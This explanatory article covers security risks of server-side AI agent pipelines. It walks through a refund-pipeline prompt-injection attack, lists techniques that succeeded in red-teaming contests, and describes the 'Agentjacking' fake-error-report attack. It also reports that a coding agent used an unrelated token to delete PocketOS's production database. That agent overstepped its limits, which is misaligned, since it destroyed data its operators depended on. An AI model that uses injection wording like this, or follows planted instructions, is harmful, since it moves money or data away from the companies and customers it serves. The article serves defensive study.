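# Security risks of server-side AI agents that call internal APIs and work with other agents

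## What is a server-side agent pipeline, and what does it trust?

A server-side agent pipeline is a group of AI agents that a company runs on its own servers for routine work such as handling refunds, paying invoices or sorting incident reports. An agent here means a large language model (LLM) run in a loop, where it chooses an action, reads the result and continues until the task ends. The agents take jobs from a queue, call the company's internal services with machine credentials and hand parts of the work to one another. A job may take minutes or hours, often with nobody watching.

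To be useful, such a pipeline has to read text that strangers wrote and hold authority, for example to send money. This combination creates the security risk. If the text can steer the model, a stranger can use the company's authority without logging in.

Most agents that companies ran in 2025 worked more closely with people than this. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports survey answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use and in-depth interviews with 20 teams. Of the surveyed systems, 92.5% served human users, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. But background work was already common. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had systems that could run asynchronously, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. The researchers gathered the data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional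 networks, so the percentages may not match current rates.

### The agent loop

Ordinary software surrounds the model and connects it to its instructions, its tools and the machine it runs on. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, calls this software the harness. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model will read: the operator's standing instructions, the task, a description of each available tool, and whatever the session has produced so far.
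2. The model reads the context and writes either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request with a tool name and arguments, for instance `get_order` with an order number.
3. The harness parses the request, finds the tool with that name and runs it. The tool is normal code. It may query a database or call another service, and it uses a credential that the operator supplied.
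4. The harness adds the tool's result to the context, and the loop starts again.

The loop stops when the model reports that the task is done, the session reaches its limit on steps or spending, or the model refuses to continue.

Step 3, which turns the model's text into an action, is short in common frameworks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) traces this step through the source code of LangChain, a popular library for building agents. LangChain looks up the tool's name in a table and runs the matching tool with the model's arguments, usually after checking their format. This check can reject an amount that is not a number, but it cannot tell whether a correctly formatted account number belongs to the right person.

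Step 4 puts the tool's result into the same stream of text as the operator's instructions. Older software can keep the two apart. A database, for example, can receive a query and a user's input through separate channels, so the input never runs as a command. LLMs have no reliable equivalent. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a response by the AI search company Perplexity to questions from the US standards agency NIST, compares plain-text prompts to code because they steer the agent's tool calls, and notes that data arriving at runtime can itself become a prompt. One consequence, as *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out, is that the sequence of tool calls is not fixed in advance and depends on a context that includes untrusted data.

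### From one agent to a pipeline

Larger jobs use several agents. An orchestrator splits the task and assigns each part to a worker agent. A company can then give each worker a shorter prompt, fewer tools and, with extra effort, a narrower credential.

The rest is standard server infrastructure. A queue is a list of waiting jobs. A worker takes the next job when it is free, so whoever submitted a job doesn't have to stay online. Saved state is data kept after a single pass of the loop, such as a case file, a checkpoint for resuming a crashed job, or an agent's notes for later. A service account is a login that belongs to a program. An internal API is an interface that a company's own software uses to reach services such as payments, customer records or deployment. A session is one run of an agent on a task, with its context, saved state and credentials.

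Two open protocols standardise the connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how agents connect to tools and the servers that offer them. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, defines how agents from different makers describe their abilities and send each other tasks.

A company could write much of this as fixed software. OpenAI's guide compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent would process an invoice. The employee checks it against the purchase order and escalates anything odd. Conventional software applies preset payment rules and stops when the input falls outside them. Companies want agents because they can interpret the correspondence and adapt when information is missing, but an agent may also continue when an employee would escalate or conventional software would stop. In the guide's example, an invoice agent notices that a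 document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and amount may both be within the agent's limits, even though nobody asked it to sign a contract.

### The refund pipeline

The running example is an invented refund pipeline with four agents. An orchestrator takes a support ticket from the queue, starts each agent in turn and stores the case file between runs.

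| Agent | What it reads | What it calls | Credential it holds | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | The ticket and its attachments | Ticket API (read) | Service account with read access to tickets | Order number, amount claimed, summary of the complaint |
| Research agent | The intake summary, order and customer records, its own notes on earlier cases | Order API and customer API (read) | Service account with read access to all orders and customers | Amount paid, account on record, a written finding |
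| Review agent | The case file and the refund policy | Case API (approve or reject) | Service account that can change a case's status | The approved case |
| Payments worker | The approved case | Payments API (`issue_refund`) | API key that can send a refund to any account | A receipt for the case file |

In the honest case, a customer writes that an order arrived broken. The intake agent extracts the order number and the complaint. The research agent finds that the customer paid $80 and that the account on record is `acct_CUSTOMER_17`. The review agent compares the case with the policy and approves it. The payments worker then calls `issue_refund` with an amount of $80 and `acct_CUSTOMER_17` as the destination, and the money goes out. In the attack, someone tries to get `acct_ATTACKER` into that last argument. (Card processors commonly return a refund to the card that paid. This payments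 API, like services that pay out to bank accounts or wallets, takes the destination from the caller.)

Untrusted text, meaning text that an outsider could have written or influenced, enters at five points:

- The ticket and its attachments, which anyone who can contact support can write.
- Order and customer records. The API is internal, but customers typed the names, delivery notes and gift messages stored behind it.
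- Responses from other services, such as a parcel carrier's tracking system that feeds the order API. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, counts both outside APIs that return crafted text and compromised services among the sources of attack.
- The research agent's saved notes, because the agent wrote them after reading material from earlier cases.
- Every handoff. Each agent after the first reads text that a model composed, and that model had itself read the ticket or a summary of it.

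Agents use their authority at every API call. The research agent's queries look harmless, but its account can open any customer's record, and OpenAI's guide warns that a company cannot always undo a disclosure. The review agent changes the status of a case, and the payments worker moves money. Even saving a note uses a kind of authority, because a later session will read it. When a request reaches the payments API, it has a valid key and well-formed arguments, but nothing in it shows whether the account number came from the customer database or from a sentence in the ticket.

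In security, a component is trusted if the system's protection fails when that component fails. Researchers differ on which components to trust. Mellafe Zuvic trusts the agent runtime and the tools but treats the model as an "untrusted parser and planner". Muruaga trusts the identity provider, the software that decides and enforces policy, the signed policy itself, the approval service and the audit log. He treats tool outputs, messages from other agents and all natural-language instructions, whatever their origin, only as data. Dehghantanha calls the model an "untrusted code generator" but also lists its weights and system prompt among the parts whose compromise undermines the whole system. These positions are compatible if one distinguishes the model's stored file, which the operator must protect, from the text the model produces, which software must check before acting on it.

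The refund pipeline as drawn does no such checking. A model approves refunds by judging text, and the money goes to whatever destination a model writes.

### What differs from a chat assistant

Someone using a chat assistant reads each answer and can stop when one looks wrong. In the pipeline, no user sees the steps. The customer sees only a refund or a refusal, and staff have to open a log to see more.

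The credentials also differ. A chat assistant that acts for one person can work under that person's login and limits. A worker has a service account, which often covers every customer because the worker has to serve all of them. Many pipelines may restrict access even less. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, modelled what they take to be common practice in agent frameworks, where the first agent receives one broad credential and passes it unchanged to its sub-agents and tools. They constructed that baseline themselves and work for a company that sells agent security, so it does not show how many businesses operate this way. The refund pipeline starts out somewhat better, with a separate account for each agent.

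The pipeline also keeps state between cases, so a false statement in the research agent's notes can turn up in cases unrelated to the original ticket, rather than misleading one person in one conversation as it might in a chat. The agents also run inside the company network, where developers often write internal APIs for callers built by their colleagues and rely on a firewall to keep strangers out. The firewall doesn't stop an agent already inside the network from calling those APIs when it acts on a stranger's text.

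Li and colleagues point out that agents can use the same privileges as people, but at machine speed. Desktop security gives people broad access because it assumes that most of them act in good faith, that auditing and real-world consequences deter many of the rest, and that people work slowly.

### Injection, hijack and excessive agency

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads while working, such as a ticket, a document or an API response. It differs from direct injection, in which the attacker types instructions to the model as its user. Li and colleagues give the example of a web page containing instructions for a browsing agent to read the user's calendar and send the entries to the attacker's server. The attack can work because LLMs cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted data.

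In a goal hijack, planted or altered text replaces the agent's assigned task with another. The intake agent is supposed to record what the customer wants, but after a hijack it might instead try to produce a summary that gets money sent to `acct_ATTACKER`. An injected instruction that fails to change the agent's task is not a hijack.

Excessive agency concerns what the agent is able to do once something has gone wrong. The term covers more functions, permissions or freedom to act without approval than the task needs. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in an open-source community's list of LLM risks, traces it to three causes:

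- Excessive functionality means tools or functions that the task does not require. In OWASP's example, an agent needs to read documents, but the add-on that its developer chose can also modify and delete them.
- Excessive permissions means that a tool's account can do too much in the systems behind it. A tool meant only to read a database may log in with an identity that can also insert, change and delete rows. Another may serve one user through an account that can open everyone's files, and the research agent's account has a similar breadth.
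- Excessive autonomy means that high-impact actions go ahead without independent verification. The payments worker fits this description if the review agent's opinion is the only check before it.

The 2026 edition of the list keeps the three parts and ranks the risk third, according to SC Media. None of the three parts requires an attacker. OWASP lists a model's own fabrications among the triggers, and the invoice agent that tried to renew a subscription had not read any hostile content.

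Any account of the harm has to separate attempts, which are harmful calls the model issues, from completed effects, which are changes or disclosures that actually occur. If the payments worker calls `issue_refund` for `acct_ATTACKER` and the API rejects the call, there is an attempt but no effect. The distinction matters when reading the research because many published attack rates count attempts. Mellafe Zuvic's rates count attempts, and his test environment blocks any real transfer. Blast radius is the harm an agent can still cause with all enforced limits in place. For the payments worker as drawn, that includes every dollar the payments API will release to its key.

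### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its legitimate authority. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. One user learned that name and gave it as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

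Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access might want a file there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the programmers would have to extend the list whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff added the licence, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

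His diagnosis is that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and had no way to express which one it meant to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, and it soon became clear that some applications needed more than two. The solution that Hardy prefers is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have none to hand over. (The word has another sense in "capability gating", which means deciding in advance which tools an agent can see and call.)

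The payments worker is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds a key that can pay any account, and it takes the account number from a case file based partly on text a stranger wrote. The payments API checks the key and finds it valid. The agent's position is worse in one respect, because Hardy's user controlled only the file name, while a ticket may influence which tool an agent calls, what arguments it passes, and how it describes the case to the next agent.

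### Two attacker positions

Threat models for agents start an attacker in one of two positions. In the weaker one, the attacker controls only content. Mellafe Zuvic defines this adversary as someone who can supply text, such as a support ticket, an email or a product description, but cannot modify the framework, the tools or the policy. Anyone with access to the refund pipeline's support form is in this position. The attack succeeds if the text leads a model to issue the wrong call and nothing stops that call.

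The stronger attacker controls an agent or its key. Muruaga allows for the full compromise of one participant, which may be a sub-agent, a tool server or the orchestrator. Dantuluri and Sundi treat credential theft as a separate case, in which the attacker copies a credential from an agent or a tool and uses it elsewhere. Neither attacker needs a persuasive ticket. Someone who controls the research agent can write `acct_ATTACKER` into the case file as the account on record, and the review agent will receive it as a normal finding. Someone who has the payments key can call `issue_refund` directly, without a ticket, a review or a model.

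A successful injection can give an attacker nearly as much power as a stolen key. Dantuluri and Sundi therefore assume that an attacker dictates every model's entire output, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority it was given. Even then, a hijacked agent acts through its harness, where software can check and record each call, whereas a stolen key works anywhere the API accepts it.

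Both papers assume that the attacker cannot break the cryptography or take over the systems that issue identities and enforce policy. Muruaga also assumes that the attacker cannot operate across sessions. This is hard to guarantee in a pipeline that saves notes between sessions, because text from a ticket on Monday may be back in an agent's context on Friday.

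## How can text in a ticket or an API response take over an agent's goal?

An attacker who can only use the support form has to redirect the pipeline through the text of a ticket. Suppose the attacker has found an order number belonging to the holder of `acct_CUSTOMER_17`, perhaps on a discarded parcel label, and files a ticket about that order. Most of the ticket is an ordinary complaint about a broken item, but in one passage the attacker imitates a routine note from the company's finance department. There the attacker writes that the payment details for this order have changed, that the new account is `acct_ATTACKER`, and that recording the change is a step before any refund.

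### From the ticket to the altered call

1. The harness places the whole ticket in the intake agent's context, below the operator's instructions. The agent's task is to extract the order number, the amount claimed and the complaint.
2. The passage describes a step in a refund, and the agent is processing a refund, so the model treats the step as part of its job. This is the goal hijack, and the agent now works to get a new account number into the case. Its summary states that the payment details have changed and leaves out that the ticket is the only source for this.
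3. The research agent looks up the order and finds an $80 payment and `acct_CUSTOMER_17`. The summary seems to explain why the two account numbers differ, so the written finding gives the new one.
4. The review agent compares the case with the refund policy. The order exists, the item arrived broken and the amount is correct, so it approves.
5. The payments worker calls `issue_refund` with an amount of $80 and `acct_ATTACKER` as the destination.

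The altered call differs from the legitimate one only in the account number, which still has a valid format. The payments worker carried out its assigned task with a false input and was never hijacked itself, so anyone monitoring only that worker would see no strange behavior.

The attack could also have failed at several points. The intake agent might have reported the passage as a customer's claim, or the research agent might have flagged the mismatch. An attacker who expects this can instead plant instructions in a different source that a later agent reads.

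### Why instructions and data mix

The model receives the operator's instructions and outside text in one input. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats this as the latest form of an old security problem.

A language model receives this input as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and calculates each new token from those before it. The harness adds markers to show which part came from the operator, which from a user and which from a tool. Developers train models to give the operator's part more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and training only makes the model tend to follow them, whereas a conventional program would enforce a rule. Nothing in the calculation prevents a sentence in a tool result from affecting the next tool call. Tool results have to affect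 what the agent does next, because otherwise it could not use the order record it had just fetched.

Attackers exploit this by imitating the more trusted parts of the input. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyzed a large public contest in which people attacked agents with planted text, in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Inserting fake reasoning steps, written as though the model had produced them, had the highest success rate, working in 4.3% of the attempts that used it. When the researchers reran successful attacks on other models, three techniques did best, each succeeding about 30% of the time: supplying a ready-made harmful tool call, imitating the formatting that separates parts of the input, and faking earlier messages from the user and the assistant.

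Even with perfect labels, the operator can't tell the intake agent to ignore all requests in support tickets, because the agent's job is to act on them. Some customers who say they have closed their old accounts are telling the truth. Acting correctly depends on which requests the ticket's writer is entitled to make, and the ticket often doesn't contain that information.

### Attacks that look like part of the task

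A crude injection tells the agent to drop its task and do something harmful instead. A task-aligned injection presents the same action as necessary for finishing the task. Mellafe Zuvic compared the two on several models and counted a trial as a success if the model attempted the unauthorized call or produced planted evidence that it had followed the injection.

| Model | Attempt rate, crude framing | Attempt rate, task-aligned framing |
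|---|---|---|
| glm-4.7 | 0.283 | 1.000 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 0.000 | 0.571 |
| mistral-large | 0.027 | 0.459 |
| Latam-GPT, English | 0.320 | 0.520 |
| Latam-GPT, Spanish | 0.240 | 0.040 |

The most striking result is for glm-4.7 (n=46), where the rate rose by 0.717 (confidence interval 0.555 to 0.827). Someone who tested that model only with crude attacks would have concluded that it resisted most of them. But for Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, the increase in English was not statistically significant, and the rate fell in Spanish. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that the drop may reflect real robustness in Spanish, but he ran a compressed version of the model without its normal tool-calling format, which could also explain the drop.

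The comparison doesn't establish why the framing has this effect. One plausible reason is that developers have trained models on many blatant attacks, so models now recognize an order to ignore previous instructions as a warning sign. Another is that developers also train agents to work out what a task requires and do it without asking, so an agent may carry out an injected instruction that is presented as a missing step.

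In a separate test of 27 models with task-aligned attacks, Mellafe Zuvic found a mean attempt rate of 0.603 for 12 low-cost models and 0.189 for 15 flagships. Individual rates ranged from zero for gemini-3.1-pro-preview and 0.087 for glm-5.2 to 1.000 for gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air, and both groups contained models with high rates. The gap matters because a company processing thousands of tickets has a reason to use cheap models for routine steps. However, he grouped the models by price and suitability for high-volume work, and does not know which ones companies run.

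A smaller test more closely resembled the refund pipeline. It used a replica of a payment agent on WhatsApp and an attack modeled on business email compromise, a fraud in which someone poses as a known contact and asks staff to change payment details. Both models in this part of the test, glm-4.5-air and gpt-4o-mini, attempted the unauthorized payout in all ten trials.

All these figures count sandboxed attempts and come from one independent author. The comparison of framings used his own set of attacks, a single way of delivering them and a single turn of conversation. The difference between the price groups has no confidence interval. The results are good evidence that wording can change the outcome enormously, but weaker evidence for the exact rate that a particular company should expect. (Whether anything stops the call after the model issues it depends on the surrounding framework, which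 the same paper audits separately.)

### Entry points in a back end

Agents on a server can encounter injection in many sources besides hostile web pages and emails, including several that look like the company's own data.

| Entry point | Who can write there | Why an agent may accept the text |
|---|---|---|
| Support tickets and attachments | Anyone who can contact support | Acting on the ticket is the agent's job |
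| Customer-record fields, such as names and delivery notes | Any customer, at sign-up or checkout | The text arrives from an internal API, perhaps months later |
| Error logs | Anyone who can send the application input that makes it fail, or send reports to the logging service | It resembles the software's own diagnosis |
| Webhook payloads | The service that sends them and, often, that service's users | The sender is a known business partner |
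| Output of other tools, such as search or document conversion | Whoever wrote the source material | The company runs the tool, so its output looks like a fact |

A webhook is a message that one service sends to another when something happens, such as when a parcel carrier reports a failed delivery. Services commonly sign these messages. The signature proves that the carrier sent the message, but the message may include a free-text comment that the carrier copied from a recipient. An attacker can also put an injection in a delivery note, which can reach the research agent through the order API without passing through the intake agent.

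An attacker can reach an agent through error logs, which few people think of as something a stranger can write. In June 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* described such an attack, which the company calls "Agentjacking". The attack used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications. A website that uses Sentry contains a public key, called a DSN, that lets any visitor's browser submit reports. Sentry documents this key as safe to publish because it only grants write access.

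The attack needs only that key. An attacker copies it from a website's source code and submits a fake error report with a command under the heading "Resolution". When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server. The command looks like Sentry's own advice for fixing the error, and the agent runs it with the developer's privileges. The attacker's code can then reach cloud keys, source-control credentials and the addresses of private repositories.

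This is a task-aligned injection in a particularly clean form. The developer asked for a fix, and the hostile text arrived labeled as one.

Tenet Security counted 2,388 exposed organizations and more than 100 agents that acted on injected errors during its tests. The first figure is the number of organizations the method might reach, not the number broken into. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Tenet reported success in 85% of controlled tests across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet also has a commercial interest in the subject. Eight days after the post, SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026) covered the launch of Tenet's product for blocking harmful agent behavior. The mechanism is easy to follow and fits the other evidence, but the 85% rate is the company's own measurement.

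The experiment tested coding agents that developers had asked for help. A back-end agent that sorts new error reports would fetch the fake report without anyone asking, possibly at night.

### The rates in a public contest

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed is the broadest evidence of how often injections succeed when many people try. The AI security company Gray Swan hosted it, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it, and CAISI contributed to the method of analysis. The research paper reports 271,588 attempts, after removal of duplicates, by 464 participants competing for $40,000 in prizes. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models tested.

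The organizers built 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for work such as e-commerce and finance; in 15, it wrote code; and in 8, it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse actions. Each scenario began partway through a legitimate task and left one place for the attacker's text, such as an email, a file or a field in a tool's response. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew the exact harmful call they needed to cause. The agent then took one turn, which could include several tool calls. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program found the harmful call and a second judge found that the agent's final answer concealed it.

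Dziemian and colleagues recorded 8,648 successful attacks, about 3.2% of all attempts. Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). The success rate was 4.82% for tool use, the category closest to the refund pipeline, compared with 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. Despite its low overall rate, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios the researchers used for this comparison, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37.

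These figures are hard to apply to a back end. The researchers call them an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn, because real attackers seldom see an agent's conversation or know its tools. But two features of the scoring lower the figures. The total number of attempts included experiments that participants never submitted for judging. An attack also had to be concealed in the agent's final answer to the user, which is unnecessary in a pipeline that nobody watches. Counting harmful calls alone, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro rises to about 16%, and resistant models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 made such calls in 1% to 3% of cases.

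The models date from 2025, and most ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so newer models may do better. The contest now recurs, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026, including scenarios with unintended financial transactions. It also describes a three-week bug bounty against the complete harnesses that companies use in production, which should reflect deployed systems better than testing a model in a prepared conversation.

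### What training and filters reduce

The choice of model matters, since attack success rates differed 17-fold between the best and worst models. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a model's general ability and its attack success rate, and attribute more of the difference to the model family and its training. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%.

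There are also signs that newer models resist attacks better. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison overstates the newer model's advantage, because contestants had been able to tailor attacks to Gemini 2.5 Pro and nobody had yet done so for Gemini 3 Pro.

Attacks tailored to a model can undo much of its apparent improvement. In January 2025, CAISI published tests of an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded in 81% of cases on tasks not used during development. The attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces they had not been designed for. The model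 is long out of date, but the same caution applies to any low success rate measured with old attacks.

An input filter examines text before the agent reads it. Some filters search for known phrases, while others use a second model trained to recognize injections. They help against copied attacks and careless attackers, but a phrase filter fails as soon as someone rewords the text. Sentry's response to Agentjacking was rather weak for this reason. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged the problem, called it "technically not defensible" at its root and added a filter for one specific string. The agents also ran the planted command even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

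A trained filter can recognize a wider range of attacks, but attackers can adapt to it as they do to the agent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined defenses against such adaptive attacks, partly through a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defenses. An attack counted only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attacks easily bypassed defenses with reported attack success rates of 0%.

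A filter may also be unable to tell a thief's refund ticket from an honest customer's. Both might say that their account has changed and ask for the money to go to the new one, and the tickets could be identical apart from the account number. No filter can separate such tickets by reading them, because the difference is who owns the account. If the filter blocks them all, staff have to handle the honest ones. Even a filter that wrongly flags only 1% of tickets would produce 100 false alarms a day in a queue that receives 10,000 daily.

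The attacker can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the contest's lowest rate of 0.5%, an attacker would need 139 attempts for an even chance and 460 for a 90% chance. At 8.5%, eight attempts would give an even chance.

Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Some attacks will never work on a given task, however often someone repeats them. CAISI repeated attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached almost 100%, so at least one task must have remained hard. But an attacker also learns from failures, and in the refund pipeline each refusal or payment provides feedback.

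A company can slow such trial and error by limiting tickets per customer and requiring a real order for each ticket. But an attacker may not need to practice on the company, because anyone can rent the same commercial model, build an imitation refund agent and test wording privately. The imitation will differ from the real pipeline, so the attack is less likely to work there, though CAISI's attacks also worked in unfamiliar settings.

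Attacks that work once tend to work again, both on the same model and on others. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded a second time on the same model. The 44 attacks that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with small changes.

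*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on an earlier public contest in which participants made 1.8 million injection attempts against agents built on 22 models. A little over 60,000 attempts, or roughly 3%, made an agent break its rules. The organizers built a test set from the successful attacks, and those attacks worked nearly 100% of the time across the agents they tested. A thief with a similar collection might need to send the refund pipeline only one ticket, so a limit on repeated tickets would not stop the attack.

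## What damage can a hijacked or mistaken agent do through internal APIs?

Once a model has issued a harmful call, the damage depends on what the internal services will accept. The same planted sentence could cause a wrong note in a case file at one company and the loss of the customer database at another. OpenAI's guide defines the maximum completed effect as the most consequential thing an agent can bring about before an independent person or system has to make another decision. In the refund pipeline, that is a finished payment to any account.

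OWASP's 2026 ranking, which combines expert opinion with incident data, moved excessive agency up from sixth place to third. Prompt injection stays first, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would not make the top ten on raw incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies defend hard against injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, says that expert opinion and incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency.

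### Functions, permissions and approval in the refund pipeline

The research agent needs two functions, one to look up an order and one to look up a customer. Suppose its developer saved time by giving it the company's complete client for the customer API, which also includes `update_customer`. If a hijacked agent can only read data, it can put a false account number in its finding, but anyone who compares the finding with the database will see the mismatch. If it can also call `update_customer`, it can write `acct_ATTACKER` into the customer's record, and the same comparison will then show no mismatch.

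Agents also get unneeded functions in other ways. The OWASP GenAI Security Project describes plugins that developers tried, replaced and forgot to remove, and tools meant to run one shell command that fail to block others. A general shell tool is especially bad because the agent can use it to send any request that its machine can send, so the list of its other tools is a poor guide to what it can do.

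Permissions belong to the credential that a tool uses. If the developer removes `update_customer` from the research agent's tools but leaves its service account with write access, the account can still change records, and another tool that uses it or a stolen key may expose that access. The payments worker needs `issue_refund`, but it does not need a key that can pay any account. If the key could refund only the original payer, a hijacked worker could still give customers refunds they were not owed, but an attacker could not send the money to another account.

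The pipeline has an approval step, but the review agent judges the case from what the earlier agents wrote. Replacing that agent with a person would help less than expected if the person saw the same file. OpenAI advises companies to show reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. For a refund, a reviewer would need to see the destination account beside the account on record, with software fetching the account on record directly from the database.

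### Why internal APIs are easy to misuse

Internal services that accept requests from any caller on the company network, or with any valid key, rely on the caller to decide whether an action is right. This was often reasonable when the caller was a fixed program. For example, if the old refund program always copied the destination from the order table, the payments API had little reason to check it again. Once an agent replaces that program, a model that has read a stranger's ticket supplies the destination, and the API still accepts it unchecked.

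The IETF's *MCP Security Considerations* describes the same problem for servers that offer tools through MCP. Such a server assumes that its arguments come from an authorized host that has vetted its inputs, an assumption that often fails in practice. The document therefore requires servers to treat every argument as untrusted. (It is an individual's draft from June 2026, posted with the internet standards body, and not an adopted standard.)

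Some services check permissions only when the agent starts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, gives a hypothetical example similar to the refund pipeline. A company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information, and the company adds a third-party scheduling component with broad access. An attacker who compromises the component can use the agent to call sensitive account-management functions. These functions should require a new check for each request, but the agent relies on cached authorization decisions.

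In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has write access across the file system. Someone outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to and nothing checks whether the person was entitled to request the deletion.

People using an administrative website usually get more protection than programs calling the API behind it. The website may ask for confirmation before a deletion and offer a way to undo it. Developers often leave these steps out of the API because a script can't click a button. An agent calls the same API but is much less predictable than a script.

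### The PocketOS deletion

An AI agent can do serious damage even when no attacker is involved. PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent working for PocketOS deleted the production database.

The two first-hand accounts, a post on X by PocketOS's founder the next day and Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), agree on the central facts. The agent found a Railway API token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production storage volume through the `volumeDelete` operation. The request had a valid token, so the API carried it out immediately. On Railway's website, users had 48 hours to undo the same action.

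Most of the detail about the agent comes from the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test environment separate from the live one. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. It then searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. The deletion took nine seconds, and the API required no confirmation. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* repeats these details but attributes them to Crane, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

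Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain an action writes a plausible explanation from the text in its context and may have no access to what produced the action. The confession also quotes a standing instruction against destructive commands, which Crane says matches Cursor's documented prompt and his own project rules. If so, the agent made the call despite having that instruction in its context.

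Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, but Abdelwahab says that Railway already offered tokens for a single workspace or project, as well as narrower access through OAuth, a standard for granting an application limited rights. He concedes that the token-creation process did not make the right choice obvious, and that PocketOS ended up with the broadest type. Both may have a point. A project token would have kept the agent out of other projects, but the limits Abdelwahab describes for Railway's own tokens restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows. A project token for managing the production site's domains might therefore still have been able to delete the site's database.

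The harm to PocketOS's customers was temporary. Crane writes that the backups disappeared with the volume and that his newest recoverable copy was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental staff faced customers without booking records, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab says that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the website, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site.

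Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated May 1, announced that volume deletions through the API now wait 48 hours before becoming final, as they already did on the website. The company also delayed deletion of the backups. The change is sensible because it works whatever the reason for the call. However, it helps only if someone notices within two days, and it leaves the token as powerful as before. It also has no equivalent for disclosures, because a leaked customer list can't be made secret again.

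A confirmation step in the API might have helped less. Crane suggests requiring the caller to type the volume's name, but an agent that can write the deletion request can probably supply the name too. His other suggestion, approval by text message or email, would work better as long as the agent can't read the messages.

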